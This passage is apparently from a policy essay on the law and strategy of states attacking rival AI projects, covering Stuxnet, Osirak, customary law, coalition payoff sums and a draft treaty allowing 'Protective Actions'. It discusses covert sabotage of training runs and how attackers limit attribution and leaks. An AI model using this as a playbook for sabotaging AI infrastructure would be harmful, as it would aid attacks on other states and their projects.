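The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel in 1981 but imposed no sanctions, and it did not condemn the attackers in 2026 even though their legal case was weak. The law affected what governments said, but the attacker's power and the victim's reputation probably mattered more. An American strike on China would probably not be tolerated in the same way, because China has a veto and trades with nearly every country.

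### Secrecy does not make an attack lawful

The Charter's ban on force applies whether or not the attacker admits what it did. In the Nicaragua case, the judges found that the United States had broken the ban by laying mines in Nicaraguan harbours in early 1984, an operation it had tried to keep secret.

Secrecy makes it harder to hold the attacker to account, because the victim must first prove who was responsible. The Security Council has never passed a resolution on Stuxnet or on Israel's 2007 raid in Syria. But secrecy also weakens any claim of self-defence, since the attacker can't report an operation to the Council and keep it hidden. The judges in the Nicaragua case said that failing to report may suggest that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

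The best-known legal assessment of Stuxnet is in the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), in which experts invited by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia explained how existing law applies to cyber operations. The manual is neither legally binding nor NATO policy. The experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it physically damaged centrifuges, but they disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. Some thought the damage was serious enough to make it one, unless the attackers could justify the operation as anticipatory self-defence.

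An armed attack gives the victim a right to use force in self-defence, but most lawyers think a lesser use of force does not. The American government has long rejected this distinction and holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right. By the American standard, if Stuxnet was an unlawful use of force, Iran could have claimed a right to use force to stop it, but not to take revenge once the danger had passed.

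A state that wants to sabotage a rival without claiming self-defence might call the operation a countermeasure. A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply. It must then give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it may skip the notice and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights.

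Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, argued in 2018 that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion need not always give notice, because doing so could reveal sensitive capabilities.

Even on the British view, a countermeasure must respond to an earlier breach of international law and must not involve force. If the Tallinn experts were right that Stuxnet was a use of force, it could not have qualified. Sabotage that passes for an accident is also hard to justify as a countermeasure, because a countermeasure is supposed to persuade the wrongdoer to comply, and a state that sees only an accident doesn't know it is being pressured.

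### Do states hide because they lack a legal case?

The political scientist Michael Poznansky thinks that law helps explain why states act covertly. His *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020) examines American attempts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War. Officials tended to intervene openly when they had a plausible legal justification. In Grenada in 1983, for example, they could cite a request from neighbouring states and the presence of American citizens on the island. They tended to hide their role when they had no such justification, as in Cuba in 1961 and Chile in the early 1970s. Poznansky argues that openly breaking a rule the United States expected others to keep would have exposed it as hypocritical and made its other commitments less credible.

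Carson offers the main rival explanation, that secrecy keeps a conflict from growing. Cuba fits both explanations, because President Kennedy had no good legal ground for invading and also feared that the Soviet Union would respond against West Berlin. The American silence about Soviet pilots in Korea fits Carson's explanation better, because the United States was keeping an enemy's secret rather than covering up its own violation.

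The attacks on nuclear sites are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Poznansky's argument. Israel in 1981 and the United States in 2026 both acted openly, although most outside lawyers rejected their legal cases. In his defence, his research concerned regime change rather than air strikes, and both governments did offer a legal justification. But the 2026 campaign was partly an attempt to encourage regime change, and the United States didn't set out its full legal theory until April. If such a weak case is enough for open action, the lack of a good one can't be the usual reason states act secretly.

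Secrecy also protects a government from argument at home. American law defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, with the intention that the government's role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The president must approve it in a written finding and inform the congressional intelligence committees, though in exceptional cases the president may inform only eight congressional leaders. The finding may not authorise anything that violates the Constitution or American statutes, but the law does not similarly forbid breaking international law.

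The definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities. Since 2018 Congress has counted secret military cyber operations among these, so they are reported to the armed services committees instead. Either way, a few legislators may object in private, while voters, courts and most of Congress have no official account to examine. Over 100 experts could dispute the 2026 campaign because the government had announced it and published its reasons, but no administration has published a legal justification for Stuxnet that people outside government could dispute.

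### An AI project breaks no treaty

A state that openly attacked an AI project today would have a weaker case than Israel or the United States had against Iran. Iran had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, and an international board had found it in breach of its obligations. The attacker of an AI project could not cite a similar breach, because no treaty forbids a state from training a powerful AI system on its own territory, and no inspectors exist who could report a violation.

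The Security Council could not authorise force against American or Chinese AI projects, because each country could veto a resolution against its own. An attacker would therefore have to claim self-defence, which is hard to apply to AI. Blum and Sa'ar could describe a weapon and an enemy that had called for their country's destruction. An AI system has many peaceful uses, so the attacker would have to show that the rival meant to use it for an armed attack. Fear that the rival might lose control of its own system would not meet that test, because an accident isn't an armed attack by anyone. Rubinstein's theory of a continuing conflict would not apply either, since the United States and China are not at war.

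A claim of self-defence is most persuasive late, when there is evidence of a specific danger, but in the strike model, attacks on chip factories cause the longest delay when they come early. An attacker could try to justify an early strike by arguing that its last window of opportunity comes years before the AI system exists. But accepting that argument would allow almost any state to bomb almost any rival's chip factory.

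The legal position of sabotage depends on what it damages.

| Attack on an AI project | How lawyers would probably class it | What might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing a data centre | A use of force, and almost certainly an armed attack | Self-defence, or authorisation by the Security Council |
| Malicious software that wrecks chips or cooling equipment | A use of force, on the Tallinn experts' reasoning. Whether it is an armed attack would depend on the damage. | The same |
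| Malicious software that spoils a training run but breaks no equipment | Unsettled. It could be unlawful interference in another state's affairs or a breach of its sovereignty. | A countermeasure, if the rival had first broken an obligation |

The saboteur in the last row has the most legal latitude, but only because no equipment breaks. A state that publicly claimed the same operation would be in the same legal position. Without a treaty, even this saboteur would struggle to identify the obligation that its rival had broken.

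China would probably respond officially to an open strike by stressing its right to develop technology in peace, much as the Council defended Iraq's right in 1981. The Global Times editorial on the CNAS study is an early indication from state media. It compared the proposal to terrorism and warned that the "global digital order" would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants, power grids or communications hubs a strategic threat. It also called for open international cooperation on AI and vowed that China would not let the "fantasy" of strikes succeed.

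The editorial cited neither the Charter nor any other legal rule, and it was written to denounce Washington. Still, its warning about labels is a serious objection to the last-chance argument, and is close to the one Ireland made about Osirak. If the attacker alone decides which technology is too dangerous for a rival to have, other states can claim the same right.

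## What rules each kind of attack leaves behind

A government can copy another state's attack whether or not the attack was lawful. To cite the attack as a legal precedent, the government also needs evidence that states claimed such attacks were lawful, because customary law depends on what states claim as well as on what they do.

### How custom forms

Customary law is unwritten and grows out of the behaviour of states. It requires a general practice and acceptance of that practice as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) explains how to test for both. The text is not binding, and the Commission only recommended that the General Assembly take note of it and commend it to states, but it follows the method that governments and international courts already used.

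A state that claimed a customary right to attack a feared technology would have to show four things:

1. States had carried out such attacks, and other states knew about them.
2. The practice was widespread, representative and consistent. It need not be old, but there is no "instant custom".
3. The attackers believed they had a legal right to act, and were not just doing what suited them.
4. Other states in a position to react broadly accepted the attacks as lawful, with little or no objection.

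The second condition requires practice by the states that a rule affects most. For AI, these include the United States and China, and neither is likely to accept a general right to bomb data centres like its own. So such a customary right probably won't form soon, whichever method attackers use.

A single attack can still affect the existing ban on force. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that conduct at odds with a rule should generally be treated as a breach, not as the start of a new rule. It added that a state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule. When Israel claimed self-defence in 1981, it accepted the ban on force and tried to widen the exception.

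### What a denied attack leaves out

The Commission considers that confidential conduct cannot help form customary law "unless and until it is known to other States". The public need not know about it. Sabotage that everyone mistakes for a failed training run therefore does not contribute to customary law.

Stuxnet is harder to classify, because nearly every government knows about it and most think they know who made it. The Commission's text does not expressly require a state to admit what it did. Aronsson-Storrier (2021), in *Concluding Remarks*, the last chapter of a book on covert operations, would count practice as soon as it is "publicly known and acknowledged". If that means acknowledged by the state that acted, Stuxnet does not count, and Israel's 2007 raid on Syria has counted only since Israel acknowledged it in 2018.

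Stuxnet lacks the second element on either test, because neither suspected sponsor has claimed a legal right to break Iran's centrifuges, and the judges in the Nicaragua case refused to attribute to states legal views they had not put forward themselves. Denial may even help preserve the rule. According to the United Nations commentary, breaches are less of an obstacle to a rule when the state denies the violation. Russia denied launching NotPetya and, in doing so, claimed no right to wipe foreign companies' computers.

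A state that denies an attack also sets no limits on when others may do the same. *The Al-Kibar Strike* (Chachko, 2018) quotes at length from Israel's letter to the Security Council about Osirak. In it, Israel justified the raid by pointing to an enemy's atomic bombs and a reactor about to start, and said it had attacked on a Sunday to spare foreign experts, though one died. Other governments could reject this argument, but they could also see which attacks it would not justify.

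Stuxnet's makers also limited their attack, designing the program to attack only equipment that matched Natanz. Investigators found this limit in the code, but no government ever announced it as a rule. An imitator could copy the idea of breaking machinery with software without limiting its targets, and nobody could accuse it of violating terms the original attackers had set.

### What other states learned from Stuxnet

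Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, called Stuxnet the first major cyberattack to cause physical destruction. "Somebody crossed the Rubicon," he said in a press account that the International Committee of the Red Cross reprints in its legal casebook. After 2010, any government could see that such an attack was possible and that Stuxnet's suspected sponsors had faced no formal penalty.

It is harder to show that this changed what governments did. The best evidence concerns Iran. *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, a National Security Agency (NSA) document from April 2013, described Iran's attacks on American banks as retaliation for Western activities against its nuclear sector. It also credited Iran with "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". The Intercept (2015), which obtained the document from Edward Snowden, reported that American intelligence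 feared Iran was studying Western attacks and replicating them.

The passage about learning, however, refers to an attack on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012, not to Stuxnet. When Iran attacked Saudi Aramco four months later, it seems to have copied the simpler method of erasing data used in that attack, rather than Stuxnet's method of breaking machines. The Council on Foreign Relations names Stuxnet among the attacks that Iran was avenging, which is a reasonable reading of "Western activities" but goes beyond the NSA's words.

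Iran also had other reasons to act. Axios' *Iran's history of hacking and being hacked* (2019) notes that the attacks on banks followed new American sanctions as well as the exposure of Stuxnet. Eisenstadt's *Iran's Lengthening Cyber Shadow* (2016) argues that cyber operations suit Iran's long-standing preference for ambiguity and for acting from a distance, and that the lack of settled norms gave it room to act. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Iran retaliated, weaker evidence that it learned from being attacked, and hardly any that it felt Stuxnet had given it permission.

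*The troubling Stuxnet effect*, a 2015 opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, argues that the United States legitimised destructive cyberattacks and made it harder for itself to call for rules against them. "Legitimised" is too strong, because no government has defended the operation. The damage to American advocacy is plausible, but it did not prevent an agreement in 2015.

### The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure

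In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary peacetime norms for cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report.

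That same day, hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, but Russia denied involvement. Russia had helped write the norm and never argued that it allowed blackouts. Denying the attack let Russia keep endorsing the norm.

The norm and the unclaimed operations have existed side by side ever since. This weakens the norm somewhat, because a rule that governments praise and secretly break gives little protection. If Stokes is right that states already treat cyberattacks as normal practice, years of unclaimed operations have created an expectation that states will tolerate them, but no legal right to carry them out.

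The norm might not protect an AI project, because governments decide for themselves which infrastructure is critical. Britain added data centres to its list in 2024, but a cluster that only trains models and serves no customers is less obviously critical than a power grid. A saboteur could also argue that the norm covers only activity that is already unlawful, though it would need to do so only if it were identified.

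### The Begin doctrine

Israel's 1981 letter ended with a promise never to allow "an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people". The promise became known as the Begin doctrine, after the prime minister. Israel followed it in Syria in 2007, without saying so at the time, and its campaign against Iran in June 2025 also fits the doctrine.

The doctrine can be read as a justification open to any state, or as a privilege that belongs to Israel alone because of its history and the threats against it. On the first reading, any state would be entitled to destroy an enemy's programme to build weapons of mass destruction. Iraq could then have cited the doctrine to justify attacking Israel's reactor at Dimona, which most experts believe produced plutonium for Israeli bombs. Iraq did fire missiles towards Dimona in February 1991, and Israel did not accept that Iraq had a right to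 do so.

A state that gives a general reason for its attack might win legal acceptance, but its enemies can then use the same reason. If it instead claims a privilege for itself alone, its enemies cannot use the claim, but the privilege is hard to turn into customary law because other states have no reason to accept a rule that only one state may invoke. A state could avoid part of this problem by tying its reason to a test that someone else applies, such as an inspectorate's finding that a country had broken a treaty. Israel could not easily propose that test in 1981, because inspectors had found nothing wrong at Osirak.

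International bodies first responded to the doctrine by restating the prohibition. The head of the IAEA told the Security Council that Israel had attacked the agency's inspection system as well as a reactor. The Council condemned the raid, and in 1985 the IAEA's member states adopted a resolution calling any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

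### What silence proves

By contrast, the Security Council did not debate Israel's raid on Syria, and few governments criticised it. Chachko thinks some may conclude that states would accept force against a nuclear threat in extreme circumstances, such as a secret reactor in a hostile neighbouring country, but she warns against assuming this. Arms Control Law's *Syria Update, and the Evolution of a Right of Counterproliferation-Oriented Preemptive Self-Defense?* (2013) goes further and describes probable "general acquiescence".

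The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller rejects both readings in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018). He argues that Israel had given no legal justification, so other states had no legal claim to accept or refuse. Under the Commission's conclusions, a state's failure to react counts as acceptance only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Heller thinks nothing calls for a reaction when the attacker claims no right. In her reply, Chachko suggests that the bombing itself or Israel's admission in 2018 might have called for one.

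Governments stayed silent partly because they knew little about the strike, since Israel and the United States withheld almost all details for seven months. But the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* notes that governments stayed quiet even after the CIA presented its evidence in April 2008.

The silence was also less complete than either scholar assumed. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, condemned the raid at its 2012 summit as a flagrant violation of the Charter. A reader of Opinio Juris pointed this out after the two had debated why the movement said nothing. The condemnation makes it hard to argue that states generally acquiesced in the raid. It also weakens Heller's explanation that the movement kept quiet because Israel had not claimed the raid, since Israel still had not claimed it when the movement condemned it.

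In *Quantum of Silence* (2019), the Harvard scholars Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum argue that no amount of silence has clear legal force by itself. They catalogued more than 400 letters, sent between 1945 and 2018, in which states told the Security Council that they had acted in self-defence. The UN does not routinely alert its members to these letters, so some governments never knew there was a claim to contest. In their summary, *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), they conclude that only certain forms of "qualified silence" may have legal effects, and that lawyers should not lightly presume them.

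They also found that scholars who cite silence as evidence usually do so to support wider rights to use force. If courts and government lawyers follow these scholars, the law will come to permit more force whenever states stay silent because they are busy, badly informed or afraid of the attacker. A government that opposed an open strike on an AI project would therefore do well to object promptly and in legal terms. After a covert attack, it would have no legal claim to answer and might not be able to identify the attacker.

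### Whether an open strike would teach the wrong rule

An attacker that explains itself may justify more than it intended. If the United States used the last-chance argument to bomb a data centre in China, China could use the same argument to bomb one in Virginia, and other governments might conclude that any state may bomb a data centre it fears. Iran said it attacked Amazon's site in Bahrain because of the company's ties to the American military, and a state at war could say something similar about most large cloud companies.

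When a state openly declares an attack, other states can at least reject its justification, as they did after Osirak. Whether they do depends on the attacker's power as well as on principle, and they are least likely to condemn a superpower. In September 2025 Iran proposed an IAEA resolution against attacks on nuclear sites, then withdrew it before the vote. Diplomats said the United States had lobbied hard against it. An open strike can therefore either strengthen or weaken the prohibition.

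### Promising not to attack

India and Pakistan adopted the opposite rule, agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear installations. In the mid-1980s Pakistan had feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Osirak. The agreement, signed on 31 December 1988, covers any direct or indirect action aimed at damaging the installations, so it rules out secret sabotage as well as air raids. The two governments have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992, including after they fought in Kargil in 1999.

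India and Pakistan's promise not to attack each other's nuclear sites seems to have some effect. In May 2025, when rumours spread that India had struck a suspected nuclear site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, the Indian air force publicly denied it. But both countries had good reasons for restraint even without an agreement, because each could already retaliate severely and fallout from a wrecked reactor could have drifted back over the border. The promise also did nothing to stop the programmes it protected, and both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

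In 2026, Mazarr proposed a similar pledge for AI, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. He presents it as the mirror image of MAIM. Washington could adopt the pledge as official doctrine and be open about its posture. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, but he sees the promises as a base for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. He would also have the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, so that the infrastructure's safety would not depend on China keeping its promise.

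Such steps resemble what diplomats call confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that these measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, while arms control sets agreed limits. They think it may be too early for arms control on AI, partly because nobody can yet verify what an AI system will do the way inspectors can measure radiation from a warhead. A promise not to attack avoids that difficulty, because either side can see whether a data centre has been destroyed without inspecting the other's models.

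The promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when a rival seemed close to superintelligence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a related pledge, in which the United States would promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A public promise works partly because breaking it damages a government's reputation, but that damage may seem trivial beside the gains from lasting dominance. Governments also change, so a sincere promise from one president may not bind the next. A promise not to attack would have the same problems, except that the temptation to break it would come from fear of being dominated.

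Patell and Guest are more hopeful where the rival is unsure of the danger, because the promise then has a smaller risk to reduce. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that decisive dominance through AI is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 10 per cent. A promise that halved the last figure would cut the combined risk to 5 per cent, which might be enough to prevent an attack even if China only partly believed the promise.

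A pledge of this kind would also protect a reckless project. Mazarr can accept that because he expects superintelligence to come gradually. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough, or fears that the rival will lose control of its system, would see the pledge as giving up the last way to stop a disaster.

Secret sabotage would be the hardest breach of an agreement to police. A missile strike on a data centre would be an obvious violation, but a government could secretly spoil a rival's training runs for years while publicly supporting the agreement. A government that kept the agreement could also face accusations every time a rival's run failed by accident.

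## Which method a lone state or a coalition would choose

Whether a government does better to hide an attack on a rival's AI project or to announce it depends partly on whether it acts alone. A rough sum shows why. For covert sabotage,

covert payoff = *D* − *a*(*E* + *L*).

*D* is the value of the delay, *E* the cost of escalation and *L* the cost in lost legitimacy. The attacker pays the last two only if others work out who it is, and *a* is the chance that they do. For a declared attack,

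declared payoff = *D* + *S* − *E* − *L*.

The open attacker is certain to incur *E* and *L*, but it gains *S*, the value of the future projects its attack deters. Leaving the rival alone scores zero.

The numbers below are invented. One point is the value the attacker places on a month's delay, so 20 points for escalation means it would give up 20 months of delay to avoid the retaliation.

| Attacker and method | *D* | *S* | *E* | *L* | *a* | Payoff |
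|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone state, covert | 12 | none | 10 | 6 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Coalition, covert | 12 | none | 10 | 6 | 0.9 | −2.4 |
| Lone state, declared | 24 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 1 | −2 |
| Coalition, declared | 24 | 10 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Coalition, declared, against a nuclear-armed target | 24 | 10 | 50 | 3 | 1 | −19 |

On these numbers, a lone state does best to sabotage in secret, and a coalition does best to attack openly. Against a nuclear-armed target, the coalition does better to leave the project alone than to try either method.

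The table rests on three assumptions: a coalition deters more because several governments are ready to repeat the attack, it loses less legitimacy because more states have accepted its reasons beforehand, and a target will hesitate to retaliate against many countries at once. Each is plausible, but the record of attacks on nuclear sites does not firmly support any of them. Open strikes have deterred little, and other governments' reactions have depended heavily on the attacker's power and the victim's reputation.

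The ranking doesn't depend on all three. If open attacks deter nobody (*S* = 0), the coalition's strike still scores 6 and the lone state's scores −6. If the coalition loses as much legitimacy as a lone state would, its strike scores 9.

Attribution and escalation matter more. Covert sabotage is worthwhile as long as the chance of attribution stays below 75 per cent (12/16). A coalition's open strike is worthwhile until the loss from escalation reaches 31. A lone state would also prefer to strike openly if it expected a weak response, since its payoff from an open strike is higher than from covert sabotage when *E* is below 14.

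The last row's figure of two years of delay for the coalition may still be too high. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that the United States or China could carry out MAIM's basic threat against the other without nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons also weaken the case for hidden sabotage. *E* is 10 in the covert rows, which is low for an attack on a project that a nuclear power considers vital. At an even chance of attribution, the lone state's covert payoff turns negative once *E* exceeds 18. So a government that wants to sabotage an American or Chinese project needs secrecy to make retaliation milder as well as less likely, and there is little evidence that secrecy makes retaliation milder in peacetime.

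The sum also treats *D* and *a* as independent, although they tend to rise together because more damaging sabotage is easier to notice. And it uses a single *a* for the rival's government, its public and third countries, which may learn the truth years apart or never.

### Why a larger group leaks more

The table gives a coalition a higher chance of attribution because every member is another possible source of a leak. Suppose each member has a 5 per cent chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* members leaks within a year is

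1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance of a leak within a year is about 10 per cent with two members and about 40 per cent with ten. The risk grows with time as it does with membership, so two members who must keep a secret for five years face the same chance of a leak as ten members do in one.

The same arithmetic shows how a coalition might arrive at an *a* of 0.9. If the lone state, which has a 50 per cent chance of being identified, adds ten partners, the chance of attribution is 70 per cent after a year. It passes the break-even point of 75 per cent after about 16 months and reaches 89 per cent after three years. A coalition could therefore avoid attribution more easily in a short covert operation than in a long campaign. But a short operation might not achieve much, because AI developers can often recover from sabotage within weeks.

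In practice, leaks are not independent, and some members are more discreet than others. A spy in one capital may read everything that the others share, so a coalition's secrecy depends more on its least careful member than on its average one.

Leaks can also spoil an open attack if they reveal it in advance. A ten-member coalition that spends six months planning a strike has a 23 per cent chance of a leak before the strike happens. An AI developer with a few hours' warning could copy its weights to another country, much as Iran apparently moved uranium out of Fordow. The open coalition's only advantage here is that it doesn't need to hide its identity afterwards.

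### The partners behind Stuxnet

Stuxnet is usually described as an American and Israeli operation, but several other countries reportedly helped. SC Media lists the lead agencies as America's National Security Agency and CIA, and Israel's Mossad, defence ministry and a signals intelligence unit. It also cites a Yahoo News report that the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and a fourth country, believed to be France, helped.

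Each partner seems to have joined because it had something the two leaders lacked. According to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), Germany supplied technical details of the Siemens systems that ran the centrifuges, and the Dutch supplied access. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, reported that the CIA and Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help in 2004. In their account, an Iranian engineer recruited by the AIVD got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company and sent back information the developers needed.

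The story changed five years later, when the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, after a two-year investigation, named a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, as the man who released the virus, according to NL Times' *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge*. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) adds that he worked in Dubai and had an Iranian wife. The two outlets disagree on whether he released the virus in 2007 or 2008. Neither account fits easily with Langner's view that contractors carried Stuxnet in without knowing it, although the attackers may have used different routes for different versions.

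If all six countries had known the whole secret from 2004 until the discovery in 2010, and each had a 5 per cent chance of leaking it per year, the chance of a leak would have been 84 per cent. With only two countries, it would have been 46 per cent. As far as anyone knows, no partner exposed the operation before a security firm found the code.

The way the partners divided the work may explain this success, though one case can't establish how often such operations leak. Cyber Daily reports that neither van Sabben nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation or what kind of virus it used. A partner that knows only its own part has less to reveal, so six countries that share a secret this way may be only slightly more likely to leak it than two.

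The same precaution meant that a country could take part without its government's consent. De Volkskrant reported that Dutch politicians knew nothing about the operation. In a commentary from Leiden University (2024), the legal scholar Wim Voermans says that the mission "could have put us in direct conflict with Iran", and that the parliamentary committee overseeing the intelligence services had not heard of it. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* calls it implausible that the Dutch services acted independently. The public record doesn't settle who in The Hague knew.

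Iran's known retaliation hit American banks and a Saudi oil company but no Dutch target. A nuclear power, however, might retaliate against a country that helped to sabotage its AI project. The sum at the start of this section treats a coalition as a single actor and counts the harm from escalation once, but a small partner could suffer much of that harm even if it contributed only one engineer.

### Between hiding and announcing

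Governments have also combined the two methods, for example by quietly enforcing a public rule. In 2003 the United States and ten other countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members pledge to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related equipment. More than 100 governments have endorsed its principles, though China has not. Members keep the intelligence behind a seizure secret, and often the seizure itself.

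In October 2003, for instance, German and Italian authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. They did not announce the seizure at the time. Libya gave up its weapons programmes two months later, but it had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since the spring. Officials have disagreed about whether the seizure was part of the Initiative.

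A coalition could treat smuggled AI chips in the same way. Unlike the victim of a corrupted training run, the buyer would know the rule in advance and know that it had lost its cargo. The buyer's leaders would not have to respond to a public humiliation. But members of the Initiative act in their own ports or on ships whose flag states agree, so their method can't reach a data centre inside a rival's territory or chips that the rival makes for itself.

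A second combination is to sabotage in secret and claim credit afterwards. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, contrast three attackers. China denied breaking into the American government's personnel office, the Syrian Electronic Army boasted of its hacks, and American officials acknowledged Stuxnet, but only anonymously. In a later study, summarised in UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, they found that whether attackers claim credit depends on the attack's purpose and on whether the attacker is a state. They argue that states mostly claim credit when they want to coerce an opponent, and then tend to do it privately, while other groups claim it publicly to show their strength and attract recruits.

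The sum gives a simple test for a public claim. Claiming makes attribution certain and adds the deterrent value *S*, so it pays when

*S* > (1 − *a*)(*E* + *L*).

The lone saboteur in the table would gain by claiming its sabotage only if *S* exceeded 8. Its *S* is 4, so it does better to keep quiet. The coalition's threshold is 1.6 and its *S* is 10, so claiming the sabotage would raise its payoff from −2.4 to 6. An attacker that expects others to identify it anyway loses little by claiming responsibility.

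This assumes that claiming the sabotage doesn't make retaliation worse, though it often might. If the coalition claims the sabotage, it breaks even at an escalation cost of 16. That margin is small against a nuclear power, but claimed sabotage could still be less dangerous than a missile strike.

If an attacker claims responsibility while it still has access to the rival's systems, it gives the rival a reason to search them. It reveals less if it waits until it has lost that access. If it waits ten years, as Israel did after bombing a Syrian reactor, it runs little risk of retaliation but deters very little in the meantime.

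The third combination is to start with covert sabotage and turn to open force if the sabotage fails, as Israel and the United States did with Iran. Israel used both on 13 June 2025. Its agents had smuggled drones into Iran before the bombing began, and Mossad released footage of the operation within hours.

Starting with covert sabotage gives a government time to negotiate and find allies. But it can make a later strike less effective, because a rival that discovers the sabotage may disperse its chips, and because strikes on chip factories work best early. To justify bombing a project legally, a state usually wants to argue that it had tried everything else, but it can't cite secret sabotage without admitting to it.

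### A treaty that allows both methods

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for a coalition, in the form of a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek is thought to have used for its R1 model. Members would also put under monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025.

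Enforcement would normally go through these steps:

1. A member that suspects another of cheating raises its concern. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation doesn't satisfy, an Executive Council can order an inspection by consensus. The host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.
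4. Protective Actions include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware.

A member may also take Protective Actions on its own initiative if it has credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence or is about to. It should treat them as a last resort and, except in an emergency, try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. Countries that never joined the treaty or that leave it are legitimate targets.

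The draft then requires the attacker to state publicly, "at initiation or as soon as security permits", its purpose, what it is attacking, and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate or impose sanctions, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. Attackers may not use the treaty as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. The 2026 campaign against Iran, which aimed partly to bring down the government, would have broken that rule.

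In the sum, the promise not to retaliate is meant to lower *E*, the review to lower *L*, and the advance warning to raise *S*. Scher and colleagues say they spelled out the threat of force, which similar agreements tend to leave implicit, because deterrence is central to the plan and clear incentives make it more effective.

The scheme has several weaknesses. A country outside the treaty has promised nothing and can retaliate as it likes. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites, and if the Council also reviews attacks by consensus, either could block a finding against itself. A member might also never issue its statement, because the statement is due only "as soon as security permits" and a saboteur can nearly always say that disclosure would endanger its sources. The treaty would then give hidden sabotage legal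 cover without the openness that was supposed to justify it.

The draft's precedents also do not show that other states would accept such attacks. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed Iraq's refusal to cooperate with UN inspectors. No treaty's own council reviewed any of these attacks. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 without a new Security Council resolution, over Russian and Chinese objections.

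The treaty would change the likely target more than anything else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next contender would probably need a couple of years. With both as members, the coalition would mostly be policing weaker countries, many of them without nuclear weapons, and the 16 in the table is the relevant figure. If either stayed out, the −19 would apply instead. The benefit therefore depends more on who has joined than on how the treaty words its provisions on force.

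Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a treaty would need much enforcement. They see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint if it could count on the other. Once leaders understood how dangerous the race was, the prospect of conflict might be enough to hold them back. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, expect states to break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it. Katzke and Futerman's argument is persuasive for governments that share their estimate of the danger. But the enforcement clause is meant for governments that think superintelligence would be good for them, and the trust dilemma doesn't describe their position.

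### An off-switch in place of an attack

Hendrycks and colleagues mention a way for several states to halt a project together, which they call "multilateral maiming (joint off-switch)". They list it with espionage, inspections and sabotage by a single state among the things that could make MAIM more stable, but they don't describe how it would work.

Scher and colleagues sketch some possibilities but leave them out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters, letting either government permanently disable the other's clusters. Chips could instead carry locks that stop them from running without regular approval from several countries. Or the members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member left the treaty.

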